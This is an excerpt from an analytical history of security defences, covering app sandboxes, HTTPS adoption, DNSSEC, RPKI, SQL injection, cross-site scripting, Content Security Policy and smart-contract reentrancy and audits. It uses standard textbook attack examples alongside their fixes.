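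| Browsers | 1993 | 2008 (Chrome) | Each maker, for its own browser | Websites and plug-ins |
| Containers | 2013 | 2018 (stronger isolation) | Docker, Linux developers and cloud companies | Ordinary Linux programs |
| Windows programs | 1985 | 2012 (new store apps only) | Microsoft, but anyone could publish | Nearly all existing Windows software |

Among the six cases, every system that had no old programs to break had a sandbox from the start. Six cases are too few to prove much, but the iPhone and Windows can be compared more closely because both are general systems for running other companies' programs.

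When Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, it did not allow outside developers to write programs for it, though some owners broke its protections to install their own. The App Store opened on 10 July 2008, according to iMore's *App Store Year Zero*. The iPhone Wiki's *Sandbox* says Apple built the sandbox on an existing framework, TrustedBSD, and introduced it in the same version of the phone's software as the App Store. Because the two arrived together, Apple could make every developer accept the sandbox before writing a first app. That September, Apple fixed a flaw in the sandbox that let one app read another's files, according to its *About the security content of iPhone v2.1*.

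Windows programs, by contrast, had always been able to open any file that the user could. Microsoft introduced sandboxed apps with Windows 8 in October 2012, but it could not force older programs into the sandbox without breaking many of them, such as backup programs, which need to read every file. Many developers kept writing programs the old way, which Windows still allowed.

Apple moved much more slowly on the Mac, which had old programs and open distribution, than on the iPhone. It required a sandbox for apps in the Mac's store from June 2012, only months before Windows 8, and Mac owners could still install unsandboxed programs from elsewhere. This suggests that the iPhone's early sandbox was not simply a result of Apple caring more about security than Microsoft did. The comparison is imperfect, because people expect a desktop computer to do more than a phone, and Apple designed the iPhone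 after two decades of viruses on PCs.

Comparing Android phones with iPhones helps separate the effect of the sandbox from that of the store. Android also had an app sandbox from its launch in 2008, but it let people install apps from outside Google's store. Cisco found that Android was the target in 99% of encounters in 2013 with malware written for particular mobile devices. The most common kind typically arrived in altered copies of legitimate apps from unofficial stores. Android ran on about four in five new smartphones that year, which explains some, but probably not all, of the difference from the iPhone. In another data set, Cisco classed 98% of the Android malware as SMSSend, a family of apps that send expensive text messages. These apps did not need to break out of the sandbox, because users had given them permission to send texts. Against such apps, Apple's tighter rules and its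 review of each app probably protected people more than the sandbox did.

That control was a burden on developers. Apple took 30% of the price of paid apps, later 15% for small companies, and a developer whose app it rejected had no other official way to reach most iPhone owners. Apple also barred apps from generating and running new machine code. This blocked a common method of attack but kept rival browsers from using their own fast engines, and Apple's rules required them to use its engine instead.

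Users had less choice as well, and governments could pressure the one company that decided what people could install. In 2017 Apple removed apps from its Chinese store that help people get around internet censorship, saying they broke local law. Since March 2024, European Union law has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. Apps from those stores still run in the sandbox because the phone's operating system enforces it. Apple could therefore have kept the sandbox without being the only seller, but it would have had less power to keep out apps that trick their users.

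## Web security: encrypted connections and hostile input

A browser's sandbox protects the computer from a hostile web page, but it doesn't protect a password sent unencrypted over a café's wireless network, or someone who opens a trusted forum where a stranger has hidden a program in a comment. Engineers had ways to prevent both attacks by about 2000. Encrypted connections reached nearly everyone after a long delay, but flaws that make websites treat hostile text as instructions are still among the most common in software.

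### What HTTPS adds to HTTP

Browsers and websites exchange pages using a set of rules called HTTP. HTTP does not encrypt messages, which pass through several networks on the way. Anyone who controls one of those networks, such as the owner of a wireless hotspot, can read a password in a message or replace a download with a malicious program.

HTTPS puts the same messages inside an encrypted connection. In outline, the browser and the website set it up like this:

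1. The website sends its certificate, a file that ties its name, such as example.com, to a public key. Other computers can use this key to check the website's digital signatures.
2. The browser checks that the name is right and that a certificate authority has signed the certificate. Certificate authorities are organisations that browser makers trust to confirm who controls a name.
3. The website signs part of the exchange with a private key that it keeps secret. An impostor can copy the certificate, which is public, but cannot produce this signature.
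4. The two computers agree on a secret key for this visit and use it to encrypt every message and detect any change.

Even with HTTPS, an eavesdropper can often see the website's name and how much data passes, as Felt, Barnes and colleagues note in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*. HTTPS also doesn't guarantee that the website's operator is honest, since criminals can get certificates for their own websites.

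### Two decades of mostly unencrypted traffic

The web reached the public in August 1991, and Netscape introduced HTTPS in about 1994, using its own encryption protocol, SSL. The invention lag was only about three years. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares internet protocols with newer ones for AI agents, reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body, published a successor to SSL in 1999 and a standard for HTTPS in 2000. But it also reports that websites used HTTPS mainly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it.

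Felt and colleagues measured how far HTTPS had spread by February 2017. They counted a website as using it by default if it redirected visitors who arrived over plain HTTP:

| Websites tested | HTTPS available | HTTPS by default |
|---|---|---|
| Google's list of 100 top sites, excluding its own | 54% | 44% |
| 100 most popular sites, by Alexa's ranking | 87% | 23% |
| About a million sites from Alexa's list | 40% | 10% |

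Alexa's top 100 sites did badly on the stricter test partly because twenty of them belonged to Google, and google.com first redirected visitors to www.google.com over plain HTTP.

People spend much of their time on a few large websites, so by most measures the majority of browsing on desktop computers was already encrypted. If that counts as general protection, the adoption lag was about 23 years and the protection lag about 26. But in Japan, only 36% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used HTTPS, compared with 63% in the United States, and Felt and colleagues could not explain the difference.

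The delay lasted so long because of the price of certificates. In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for one name and $766 for a certificate that covered all of a website's subdomains. Symantec, one of the five, charged $597 extra for a more modern kind of key. Encryption itself was not the obstacle. Aas, Barnes and colleagues say in *Let's Encrypt* that modern versions slow typical applications by a negligible amount, unlike the stronger memory defences.

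Besides buying a certificate, a website's administrator had to generate keys with obscure commands, prove control of the domain name, wait for the certificate, and configure the server. The process often took over an hour even when the certificate arrived immediately. Most administrators had to repeat it every year or so, and about 20% of trusted certificates expired before anyone renewed them. A 2013 study found that administrators had set up only 45% of certificates correctly, and that about 13% were so badly configured that some visitors could not reach the website.

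Owners of small websites had little reason to get a certificate, because they had to pay for it while visitors bore most of the harm when a site lacked one.

### How the delay ended

Two groups began working on an automatic certificate authority at about the same time, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the other at Mozilla. They began working together in May 2013 and opened Let's Encrypt to the public on 3 December 2015. It issues certificates for free and without requiring human approval.

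Software on the website asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate for a domain such as example.com. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code, and the software puts a file containing that code at an agreed address on example.com. Let's Encrypt fetches the file and issues the certificate if the code is right, because only someone who controls the website could have put the file there. Certificates last 90 days, and few administrators want to renew them by hand that often, so they have a reason to let the software do it.

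By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued more than 538 million certificates and had more in use than all other authorities combined. The organisation spent about $3 million in 2018 and had 13 full-time staff in 2019. Its hardest problem was getting browsers to accept its certificates. Buying an authority that browsers already trusted would have cost an estimated $1 million to $8 million, but one such authority, IdenTrust, agreed to vouch for Let's Encrypt. This history suggests that much of the delay was not inevitable. The checking procedure uses ordinary web requests and digital signatures, which engineers had in the 1990s, and the annual budget was tiny compared with what large technology companies earned from the web.

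Besides Let's Encrypt, the US government and browser makers also pushed websites to adopt HTTPS. The government required all federal websites to support it by the end of 2016. 18F (2017), a government technology office, found that the share of the executive branch's .gov domains using HTTPS had gone from a clear minority to a clear majority since the order. The government had overtaken the private sector, which suggests that agencies were not just following a general trend. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to enter passwords or card numbers on unencrypted pages, and in 2018 Chrome started labelling every HTTP page "Not secure".

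How much each change contributed is hard to determine. The share of sites in Google's top 100 that used HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year before February 2017, mostly before the new warnings appeared, though browser makers had already announced some of them. Felt and colleagues credit this rise to public demand, which had grown after revelations about surveillance, and to new browser features that worked only over HTTPS. They credit the growth among smaller websites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace. A platform can turn on HTTPS for all its customers at once, including those who know nothing about certificates.

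The change was fast once it began. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that HTTPS carried about 30–45% of Chrome page loads in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, where it levelled off. Excluding private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, the 2025 figures were nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Macs.

Firefox's figures are lower. ISRG (2025), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, uses them to estimate the encrypted share at around 80% worldwide and near 95% in the United States. Some of the remaining traffic probably comes from private networks, and the two browsers have different users and count pages differently. Even visits to the same sites can produce different percentages. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who run one encrypted search and visit the same nine unencrypted websites. The person who opens each result in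 a new tab loads one encrypted page out of ten, or 10%. The person who returns to the search page between visits loads it again each time, so about 50% of the pages are encrypted.

### Asking before an unencrypted connection

Chrome went further in October 2026, when it began asking all users by default for permission before opening a public website without HTTPS. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026) that the old "Not secure" label appeared only after the browser had made the connection, when an attacker might already have changed the page. People also often overlooked the label. It never appeared when a website answered over HTTP and immediately redirected the visitor to HTTPS, although an attacker could take over the connection at that moment.

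Google could hardly have done this in 2015, when 55–70% of page loads were unencrypted. Users would have seen the warning constantly and learned to click through it, as programmers learned to ignore lint. When Google tested the change on a small share of users in 2025, the median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Chrome also does not repeat the warning for websites that a user visits regularly.

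Google had offered the same setting as an option since 2022. It was reasonable to wait for HTTPS to become normal before making it the default, but HTTPS use was already about as high in 2020 as in 2025. Thompson and colleagues say that many of the organisations still using HTTP would not have found it especially hard to switch and had simply neglected to do so. Some of the last six years of delay therefore look avoidable.

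### DNSSEC and RPKI

Two other internet systems needed similar protection, and neither had anything like Let's Encrypt and the browser makers working together to spread it.

The Domain Name System, or DNS, is the directory of names and addresses that the Princeton researchers exploited in their attack on Java applets. Ordinary DNS answers are unsigned, so an attacker can forge them and send visitors to the wrong machine. DNSSEC, whose current form dates from 2005, adds signatures. The owner of example.com signs its entries, the operator of .com publishes a fingerprint of the owner's key, and the operator of the directory's top level does the same for .com. A computer that looks up the name can check the whole chain.

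*Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), published by APNIC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports that the rate of checking signatures had reached 36% in 2025, but only 7% of domains had the link from the directory above them that makes checking possible. Setting up that link often takes several manual steps on different companies' websites, much as setting up certificates once did. If an owner makes a mistake, everyone whose provider checks signatures loses access to the website, possibly until stored copies of the bad entry expire. Owners who adopt DNSSEC therefore risk taking down a working website for benefits that visitors can't see.

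HTTPS has also made DNSSEC seem less urgent. If a forged DNS answer sends a browser to an impostor's machine, that machine normally has no valid certificate for the name, and the browser warns the user. DNSSEC still helps, because an attacker who forges the DNS answers that a certificate authority receives might be able to get a certificate for the name.

The Netherlands shows that the technology was not the main obstacle. APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) reports that about 60% of .nl domains had DNSSEC that year, apparently because of incentives, including money. In .com, about 7 million of roughly 160 million domains had it that year. Switzerland, Sweden and several other countries now update the link automatically. Operators of .com and similar domains need permission to do this from ICANN, which coordinates internet names. Engineers have recently published guidelines meant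 to make that approval easier.

RPKI protects routing between the tens of thousands of separate networks that make up the internet. These networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and traditionally they have accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008 a Pakistani telecommunications company tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread abroad, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the record.

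The system works only if some networks publish records and others check them. *Flexsealing BGP Against Route Leaks* (2020) describes how this discourages adoption, since publishing records seems pointless until other networks check them, and checking achieves little while few records exist. The first full public service for creating records opened in Europe in 2011. *RPKI* (2024) recounts that large networks began to join in 2018, when the internet company Cloudflare announced its support, and that Google and Amazon followed. By 2020, valid records covered about 20% of address blocks.

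Coverage has grown since then. According to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), 60.3% of routes for IPv4, the older and still dominant form of internet address, had valid records in February 2026, about six percentage points more than a year earlier. In Indonesia, coverage rose from just over 60% to 90.6% within a year. Rejecting false routes is less common, and it protected only 26.6% of the points from which APNIC measured the internet.

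About 2% of routes conflicted with the published records, and some of those conflicts came from mistakes in the records rather than attacks. A network that rejects conflicting routes may therefore cut its customers off from legitimate websites because of somebody else's mistake. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) calls the fear of losing traffic the main obstacle to rejecting them. A false positive does more harm here than in static analysis, where a programmer can ignore a wrong warning, because customers will notice a missing website.

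### When a website mistakes data for a command

HTTPS protects a message on its way to the website, but the message itself may be an attack. Many websites keep their information in a database and retrieve it with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a page looks up a customer by name, and the programmer builds the command by joining pieces of text:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
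db.execute(query)
```

If a visitor types `Ann`, the database receives this command and returns Ann's record:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Ann'
```

If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the database receives this one:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every customer's record. In this attack, called SQL injection, the computer treats data as instructions, as it does in a buffer overflow that runs the attacker's input. The same code also fails for an honest customer called O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the name early.

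A parameterized query keeps the two apart:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The database first works out the structure of the command, with the question mark as a placeholder for a value. It then compares each customer's name with whatever the visitor typed, without interpreting that text as SQL. An attacker who types `' OR '1'='1` now only searches for a customer with that name, and finds none. A placeholder cannot stand for the name of a table or column, so a programmer who lets visitors choose which column to sort by must compare their choice with a fixed list.

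This protection is older than the web. IBM's databases accepted placeholders in the 1980s, mainly so that a program could prepare a command once and run it many times with different values. The invention lag was therefore negative, as it was for bounds checks in C. But PHP with the free database MySQL, one of the most popular ways to build a website, lacked the tool until 2004, when MySQL 4.1 added parameterized queries and PHP gained a matching interface. PHP kept the old interface, which had no placeholders, until 2015.

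Jeff Forristal, writing as Rain Forest Puppy, published what was probably the first public description of SQL injection in Phrack on 25 December 1998. He told eSecurity Planet in *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) that he had come across it while writing about how to break into Windows servers. Eleven years later, an IBM security researcher told eWeek (2009) that criminals had learned to use the method broadly only in the previous year and a half. Buffer overflows had a similar period of limited use between the Morris worm and the 1996 article, but during the decade when SQL injection was not yet widely used, programmers wrote an enormous number of websites that built database queries by joining strings.

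PHP tried a default protection called magic quotes, which put a backslash before every quotation mark in visitors' input. It worked badly because it changed the text in the same way however a program would use it. The name O'Brien appeared on web pages as O\'Brien. If a database command contained a numeric comparison such as `id = 5`, an attacker could replace the 5 with `5 OR 1=1`, which has no quotation marks to alter. PHP's developers removed the feature in 2012.

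### Cross-site scripting

Attackers can also aim hostile text at other visitors. Web pages can contain small programs called scripts, usually written in JavaScript, which Netscape added to its browser in 1995–96. A script could be dangerous if it could read whatever else was open in the browser, such as a bank statement. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read or change a page from another. According to Ruderman's *The Same Origin Policy*, Mozilla treated two pages as having the same origin if they shared a protocol (such as HTTPS), a host (such as bank.example), and a port (a number that identifies a service on that host).

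The general rule probably dates from 1996, although histories often date the policy to 1995. Ruderman traces it to Netscape Navigator 2.0, the finished version of which came out in March 1996, according to Web Development History. An account that Nielsen quotes in *The Birth of "Disable JavaScript"* attributes the general rule to version 2.0.2, which Netscape released after a series of security holes and the resulting bad press. In either case, the protection came within about a year of the danger, and every user of the new browser had it by default.

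The policy does nothing, however, about a script that arrives from the trusted website itself. Suppose a forum puts visitors' comments into its pages unchanged, and someone posts this one:

```html
Nice photo! <script>sendToAttacker(document.cookie)</script>
```

Here `sendToAttacker` stands for code that sends data to a computer the attacker controls. Another reader's browser receives the comment as part of the forum's page, so it runs the script with the forum's origin. The script can then post messages in the reader's name. It can also read the cookies that keep the reader logged in, unless the forum has marked them off limits to scripts. Engineers at Microsoft named this attack cross-site scripting in January 2000, and CERT/CC published an advisory about it the next month. In October 2005 a script that Samy Kamkar planted in his MySpace profile copied itself to the profiles of more than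 a million users in under a day.

The basic remedy is escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning. If the forum changes `<` to `&lt;`, the browser displays the symbol instead of treating it as the start of an instruction. For years, programmers had to do this by hand wherever a page displayed text from outside. If a website has 1,000 such places and its programmers remember 99% of the time, they miss ten, and any one of those is enough for an attack.

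Web frameworks, which are collections of ready-made code for building websites, can reverse this by escaping everything unless the programmer asks for an exception. The page templates in Zope, an early framework, did this from about 2001. Two much more popular frameworks followed, Django with version 1.0 in 2008 and Ruby on Rails with version 3 in 2010. Programmers who chose these versions were protected in most places even if they knew nothing about the attack. The protection is incomplete because the right form of escaping depends on where the text goes. For example, a link that begins with `javascript:` can run a script without containing any of the characters that a framework normally replaces.

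Automatic escaping avoided the trouble with magic quotes because the framework escapes text as it writes the page, when it is clear that the text is going into a web page and not a database.

### Content Security Policy

Content Security Policy, or CSP, is a second line of defence for cases where escaping fails. The website sends the browser a list of allowed script sources, and the browser refuses to run scripts from anywhere else. In the forum example, the browser would refuse to run the script inside the comment because the comment is not on the list. Firefox supported an early version in 2011, and the web's standards body had a nearly final specification in November 2012.

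In 2016 Lukas Weichselbaum and three colleagues at Google examined some 26,000 different policies used by about 1.7 million hosts. About 95% of the policies that tried to restrict scripts were ineffective, and over 99% of the hosts had policies that gave no protection against cross-site scripting.

Many websites had scripts written directly into their pages. Moving them to separate files was a lot of work, so the owners used a setting that allowed all such scripts, including an attacker's. Other owners approved large outside hosts so that their sites could load useful code from them. Of the 15 hosts approved most often, 14 also offered something an attacker could use to run any script they chose. An owner could therefore follow the instructions and see no errors, yet have no protection.

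Weichselbaum's group recommended a different kind of policy. The website generates a new random number each time it sends a page and attaches it to every script that belongs there, and the browser runs only scripts with that number. An attacker who posts a comment containing a script can't guess the number in advance, so the browser won't run the script. StackGuard's canaries rely on the same idea. But each website's programmers have to add the number to their scripts and rewrite any code that doesn't work under the stricter policy.

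### Making unsafe code fail to compile

Google took another approach in its own code, using types to distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. In the database example, the joined string and the fixed command with a question mark are both ordinary text, so the computer accepts either. Google's programmers instead use a database function that accepts only a special type of query, which they can build only from text written in the source code. Text from a visitor can enter only as a parameter, and a program that joins a visitor's name to the command does not compile.

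A similar type for web pages accepts only text that the framework has escaped or that a programmer has built with approved functions. Security specialists review the few places that need an exception, much as Rust programmers confine risky operations to `unsafe` blocks. Google has reported that the hundreds of web applications it built this way together averaged less than one cross-site scripting flaw a year.

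That result is very good, though the count is Google's own and includes only flaws that somebody found and reported. As with static analysis, Google also had a central team that could convert old code before turning on the rule. A small company whose website runs on an old version of PHP and a dozen add-ons has no such team.

### Why browser makers could not do the same for hostile input

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, ranked cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second in its 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. It ranks weaknesses by how often they appear in public vulnerability records and how severe those vulnerabilities are. The method gives a small add-on with a few hundred users the same weight as a major product, and many of the recorded flaws are in add-ons for the publishing system WordPress. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about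 the most popular websites, but it shows that programmers are still making these mistakes in large numbers, 25 years after cross-site scripting got its name.

The table compares the protections by who has to act before they work:

| Protection | First version | Who has to act | How far it has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-origin policy | 1996 | Browser makers | Default in all major browsers |
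| HTTPS | About 1994 | Each website or its host | 95–99% of Chrome page loads since about 2020 |
| Automatic escaping | About 2001 | Makers of frameworks | Default in Django since 2008 and Rails since 2010 |
| Parameterized queries | 1980s | Each programmer, for each query | Usually optional |
| Content Security Policy | 2011 | Each website | Optional, and mostly ineffective in 2016 |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Domain owners, directory operators and internet providers | 7% of domains linked, 36% checking |
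| RPKI | 2011 | Address holders and network operators | 60% of IPv4 routes covered, 27% of measuring points protected |

Protections spread faster when a few organisations could turn them on for everyone else than when millions of people had to make the effort separately. HTTPS spread slowly for about 20 years because it depended on those separate efforts. Adoption sped up when Let's Encrypt removed most of the work, hosting companies turned encryption on for their customers, and browser makers put pressure on the remaining websites.

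Browser makers could apply that pressure because a browser can determine with certainty whether a connection is encrypted. It cannot determine whether a forum's owner meant to include a particular script, because the attacker's script and the forum's own arrive in the same page over the same connection. It also cannot inspect how the website builds its database queries. Blocking every suspicious script would break many legitimate websites. Google removed a filter for suspicious scripts from Chrome in 2019, partly because attackers could bypass it and partly because it sometimes blocked legitimate code.

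Framework defaults are the nearest equivalent to a browser maker's default, but they mostly protect websites built or updated after the defaults change. A website from 2005 whose owner got a free certificate in 2016 has had encrypted connections ever since, but it may still build its database queries by joining strings.

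## Smart contracts: auditing programs that hold money

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that thousands of computers keep jointly. It can hold digital money, and it pays out automatically whenever somebody calls one of its functions and meets the conditions in its code. Anyone can study the program and look for flaws to exploit, and nobody reviews a payment before it goes out. A website's owner can repair a flaw once someone points it out, but the author of a smart contract usually can't change the code after publishing it.

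Ethereum, the first widely used blockchain for such programs, opened in July 2015. Programmers write most of its contracts in a language called Solidity.

### How one depositor can empty a contract

The Solidity function below lets people withdraw what they have deposited. `msg.sender` is whoever called the function, and `balances` records how much the contract owes each depositor.

```solidity
function withdraw() public {
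    uint amount = balances[msg.sender];
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok);
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

The line with `call` sends the money, and the last line sets the depositor's record to zero. On Ethereum, a depositor can be another contract, which may run its own code when money arrives. This allows an attack called reentrancy.

Suppose the contract holds 100 units, one of which belongs to an attacker. The attacker calls `withdraw`, and the contract sends one unit. When the unit arrives, the attacker's code calls `withdraw` again, before the first call reaches its last line. The record still shows one unit for the attacker, so the contract sends another. After 100 calls the contract is empty.

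The programmer can fix the flaw by setting the record to zero before the payment. The second call then finds a record of zero and sends nothing. If the payment fails, `require` undoes everything the function has done, so an honest depositor loses nothing. But the order must be right in every function that uses the same record. *Known Attacks*, from Ethereum Contract Security Techniques and Tips, warns that an outside contract can take control and change data the calling function did not expect to change. For example, while receiving the money, the attacker could call a different function that transfers the same balance to an accomplice.

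### The DAO

By late May 2016, thousands of people had put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into The DAO, a contract that acted as an investment fund. Reentrancy was already well known, according to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), because the security firm Least Authority had identified it in an audit of Ethereum and the programmer Peter Vessenes had recently published a warning. Vessenes's example, which BokkyPooBah copied to a question-and-answer site for Ethereum programmers, paid depositors before setting their records to zero, like the function above. On 12 June, Stephan Tual, a founder of the company that had written The DAO's code, assured investors that the flaw put none of their money at risk.

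The theft happened on 17 June, and Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's main designer, described it the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016). The attacker had called the function for splitting off from the fund, then called it again from within that call, collecting ether many times in a single transaction. The loss was about $60 million.

The DAO's own rules kept the attacker from spending the money for several weeks. On 20 July most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Others, who objected that contracts were supposed to be final, kept using the old version, now known as Ethereum Classic. Few later victims could expect a rescue on that scale.

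### Tools within months

That October, *Making Smart Contracts Smarter* (Luu, Chu and colleagues, 2016) presented Oyente, one of the first analysers for smart contracts. Oyente uses symbolic execution, a method from the 1970s. It works through the code with symbols in place of actual values, collects the conditions along each path, and checks whether any input could satisfy them all. To look for reentrancy, it checks whether a caller who has reached a payment could reach it again before the records change.

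The invention lag was therefore at most 15 months, against 20 to 25 years for the first defence against buffer overflows in C. The analyser Mythril followed in 2017. In 2018 the security company Trail of Bits released Slither, a fast static analyser, and Echidna, a fuzzer. Echidna calls a contract's functions with random inputs to find a sequence of calls that breaks a rule written by the programmer. Formal verification tools try to prove that no sequence can break the rule. A suitable rule for the contract above is that it must always hold at least as much money as it owes. The faulty function breaks this rule as soon as it pays out, because the contract then owes 100 units and holds 99.

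Companies also sold audits, in which specialists read the code before its owners published it. OpenZeppelin (2026), one such company, says it has carried out more than 900 audits and found over 10,000 vulnerabilities.

One reason for the speed is that researchers could use existing methods of analysis. They could also download contracts to test from the blockchain, whereas Coverity's engineers had struggled to get customers' code. Most Ethereum contracts are short, and all of them run on the same simple virtual machine, so researchers did not have to handle 18 dialects of C.

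Money was the other reason. *Smashing Ethereum Smart Contracts for Fun and ACTUAL Profit*, Mueller's paper on his tool Mythril, is named after the 1996 Phrack article on buffer overflows. It points out that early hackers could mostly hope for the respect of their peers, while a flaw in a contract might pay a hacker directly. The money at stake also gave contract owners a reason to hurry.

Changes to the language came more slowly. Two days after the theft, an Ethereum Foundation blog post (2016) proposed that programming tools should highlight dangerous patterns and make developers justify using them, much as Rust does with `unsafe`. Solidity did adopt a strong default against another fault. A number too large for its storage used to wrap round to a small one, so a contract could badly miscount its money. Since version 0.8, released in December 2020, a contract cancels the transaction instead,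 unless its programmer has switched off the check. The protection lag was about five and a half years, and the protection covers only contracts compiled since then.

Reentrancy has no such default, and the usual lock against it is optional library code. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 attacks from 2020 to 2026 and still attributes 9% of them to reentrancy.

### What the early tools caught

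A review article from early 2022 described 140 tools, according to *Evolution of Automated Weakness Detection in Ethereum Bytecode* (2023), but many were unmaintained.

*Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Durieux and Abreu, 2019) first tested nine tools on 69 contracts with 115 known flaws. Together the tools found 48 (42%). Mythril alone found 31, the most of any tool, and Mythril and Slither together found 42. The nine tools found seven of the eight reentrancy flaws, but only five of the 19 in which a contract failed to check who was calling it. The contracts averaged only 55 lines and most came from public collections of examples, so they were probably easier to analyse than contracts that hold large sums.

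The second test used 47,518 contracts from Ethereum, and nobody knew which of them were actually flawed. At least one tool reported a flaw in 93% of them, according to the table of results (the summary gives 97%). At least one tool flagged 14,747 contracts for reentrancy, but four or more tools agreed on only 133. Most of the warnings were probably false or harmless. A separate study by Perez and Livshits supports this. It found that attackers had exploited only 1.98% of about 23,000 contracts that six research papers had reported as vulnerable, though some of the others may have held too little money to be worth stealing.

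Neither test shows whether the tools could have prevented serious thefts. Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023), in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, therefore started from the thefts. They took 127 large attacks on decentralised finance, or DeFi, which means contracts that offer services such as loans and currency exchange. They then ran five tools, including Slither, Mythril and Oyente, on the contracts that attackers had robbed:

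| | Attacks | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks in the study | 127 | $2,332 million |
| Attacks that used a kind of flaw the tools look for | 32 | $272 million |
| Attacks whose flaw at least one tool found | 11 | $150 million |

The tools could have prevented just under 9% of the attacks and about 6% of the losses. All 11 of these attacks used reentrancy. Slither found all of them, Mythril found one and Oyente found none. Slither also reported reentrancy in 69 other cases, which Chaliasos and colleagues did not check one by one but expected to be mostly false alarms or unexploitable.

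The 9% probably understates what the tools achieved. If a programmer ran Slither, saw the warning and fixed the flaw, no theft followed and the contract never entered the study. On the other hand, the figure includes cases where nobody might have picked out the one important warning from the rest.

Chaliasos and colleagues also surveyed 27 developers and 22 auditors, most of whom worked on leading projects. Only two developers said their organisations used no security tools. By that measure, the tools had reached general use among leading projects within about eight years of Ethereum's launch. However, only 10% of the developers invited had replied, and those who did may have cared more about security than the rest. The adoption lag was short, but the tools missed most of the flaws that were costing people money.

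### Flaws in the business rules

Of the 127 attacks, 42 exploited a missing rule or check and 29 manipulated a price that the contract relied on. A general analyser can't easily find such flaws because they depend on what the contract is supposed to do. Whether a customer may give away part of a deposit, for example, depends on the business, whereas writing past the end of an array is wrong in every program.

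Euler, a lending service, allowed that. Customers could borrow against their deposits, and most functions checked that the remaining deposit still covered the loan. Programmers later added a function for donating part of a deposit to Euler's reserves but left out the check. In March 2023 an attacker built up a huge loan, donated enough to make the account insolvent, and used a second account to buy out the first at the discount Euler offered to anyone who cleared bad loans. The attacker took about $197 million and later returned nearly all of it. Each step was valid Solidity, with no arithmetic error or reentrancy.

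More recent cases follow the same pattern. In October 2026, according to SlowMist, which keeps a database of thefts, a lending contract called TranchePool counted a scheduled repayment as received when the date changed, although nobody had paid it. This restored the borrowing limit, and an attacker drew about $1 million a second time. In September, according to Rekt, a site that investigates such thefts, an attacker raised the price of a token belonging to the lending service Tectonic about 300-fold and borrowed $120 million against it. The blockchain's operators then rolled back almost 11,000 blocks of transactions to recover most of the money. Prices of new tokens sometimes rise very fast, so an analyser can't treat a rise alone as a fault.

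Contracts also depend on one another. Frank, Aschermann and Holz (2020), in *ETHBMC*, examined eight early analysers and found that they only partly supported analysis across several contracts.

Fuzzers and proof tools can catch logic errors if someone writes down the right rule, such as "no customer may end a transaction owing more than the deposit covers". Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that such tools might have prevented another 47 of the 127 attacks, or 37%. That is an upper limit, because it assumes the programmer who forgot the check in the code would have remembered to write the rule.

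Much of the work therefore falls to human auditors. In the survey, 76% of them spent no more than a fifth of their time on tools. Auditors miss flaws too. Six firms had audited Euler's code over two years. One company, Sherlock, had arranged a review of the change that introduced the flaw. It had also insured Euler against theft, and it accepted a claim for $4.5 million. Several leading firms had audited Balancer, a trading service from which an attacker took more than $120 million in November 2025. Xiao, Killian and colleagues explain that the program rounded numbers in the wrong direction. An audit also covers only one version of the code. Nomad, a service for moving money between blockchains, lost about $190 million in August 2022 because of an error its programmers had introduced in an update after an audit.

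These cases do not prove that audits are useless. Projects with a lot of money are more likely both to pay for an audit and to attract thieves, and nobody can count the thefts that auditors prevented.

### Tezos and Move

Some designers tried to make contracts easier to check from the start. Tezos, a blockchain that opened in 2018, has a contract language designed for formal verification. A function in a Tezos contract returns a list of payments and calls, which the blockchain carries out only after the function has finished and saved its records. The contract therefore cannot call another contract halfway through a function, which rules out the attack on `withdraw`. The designers of Tezos published their plans in 2014, before Ethereum opened, so Ethereum's programmers could have known of an alternative, much as C's designers knew of Multics.

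Facebook announced the language Move in 2019 for a digital currency that it later abandoned. Move treats money as a type of data that a program can pass on but can't copy or accidentally destroy, and the blockchain checks this before it accepts a contract. Originally, a Move function could also call only code that was known in advance, so a contract could not hand control to an unknown depositor. Programmers can write rules for a contract, and a tool called the Move Prover tries to prove that the contract follows them. Two blockchains that use Move, Aptos and Sui, launched in 2022 and 2023.

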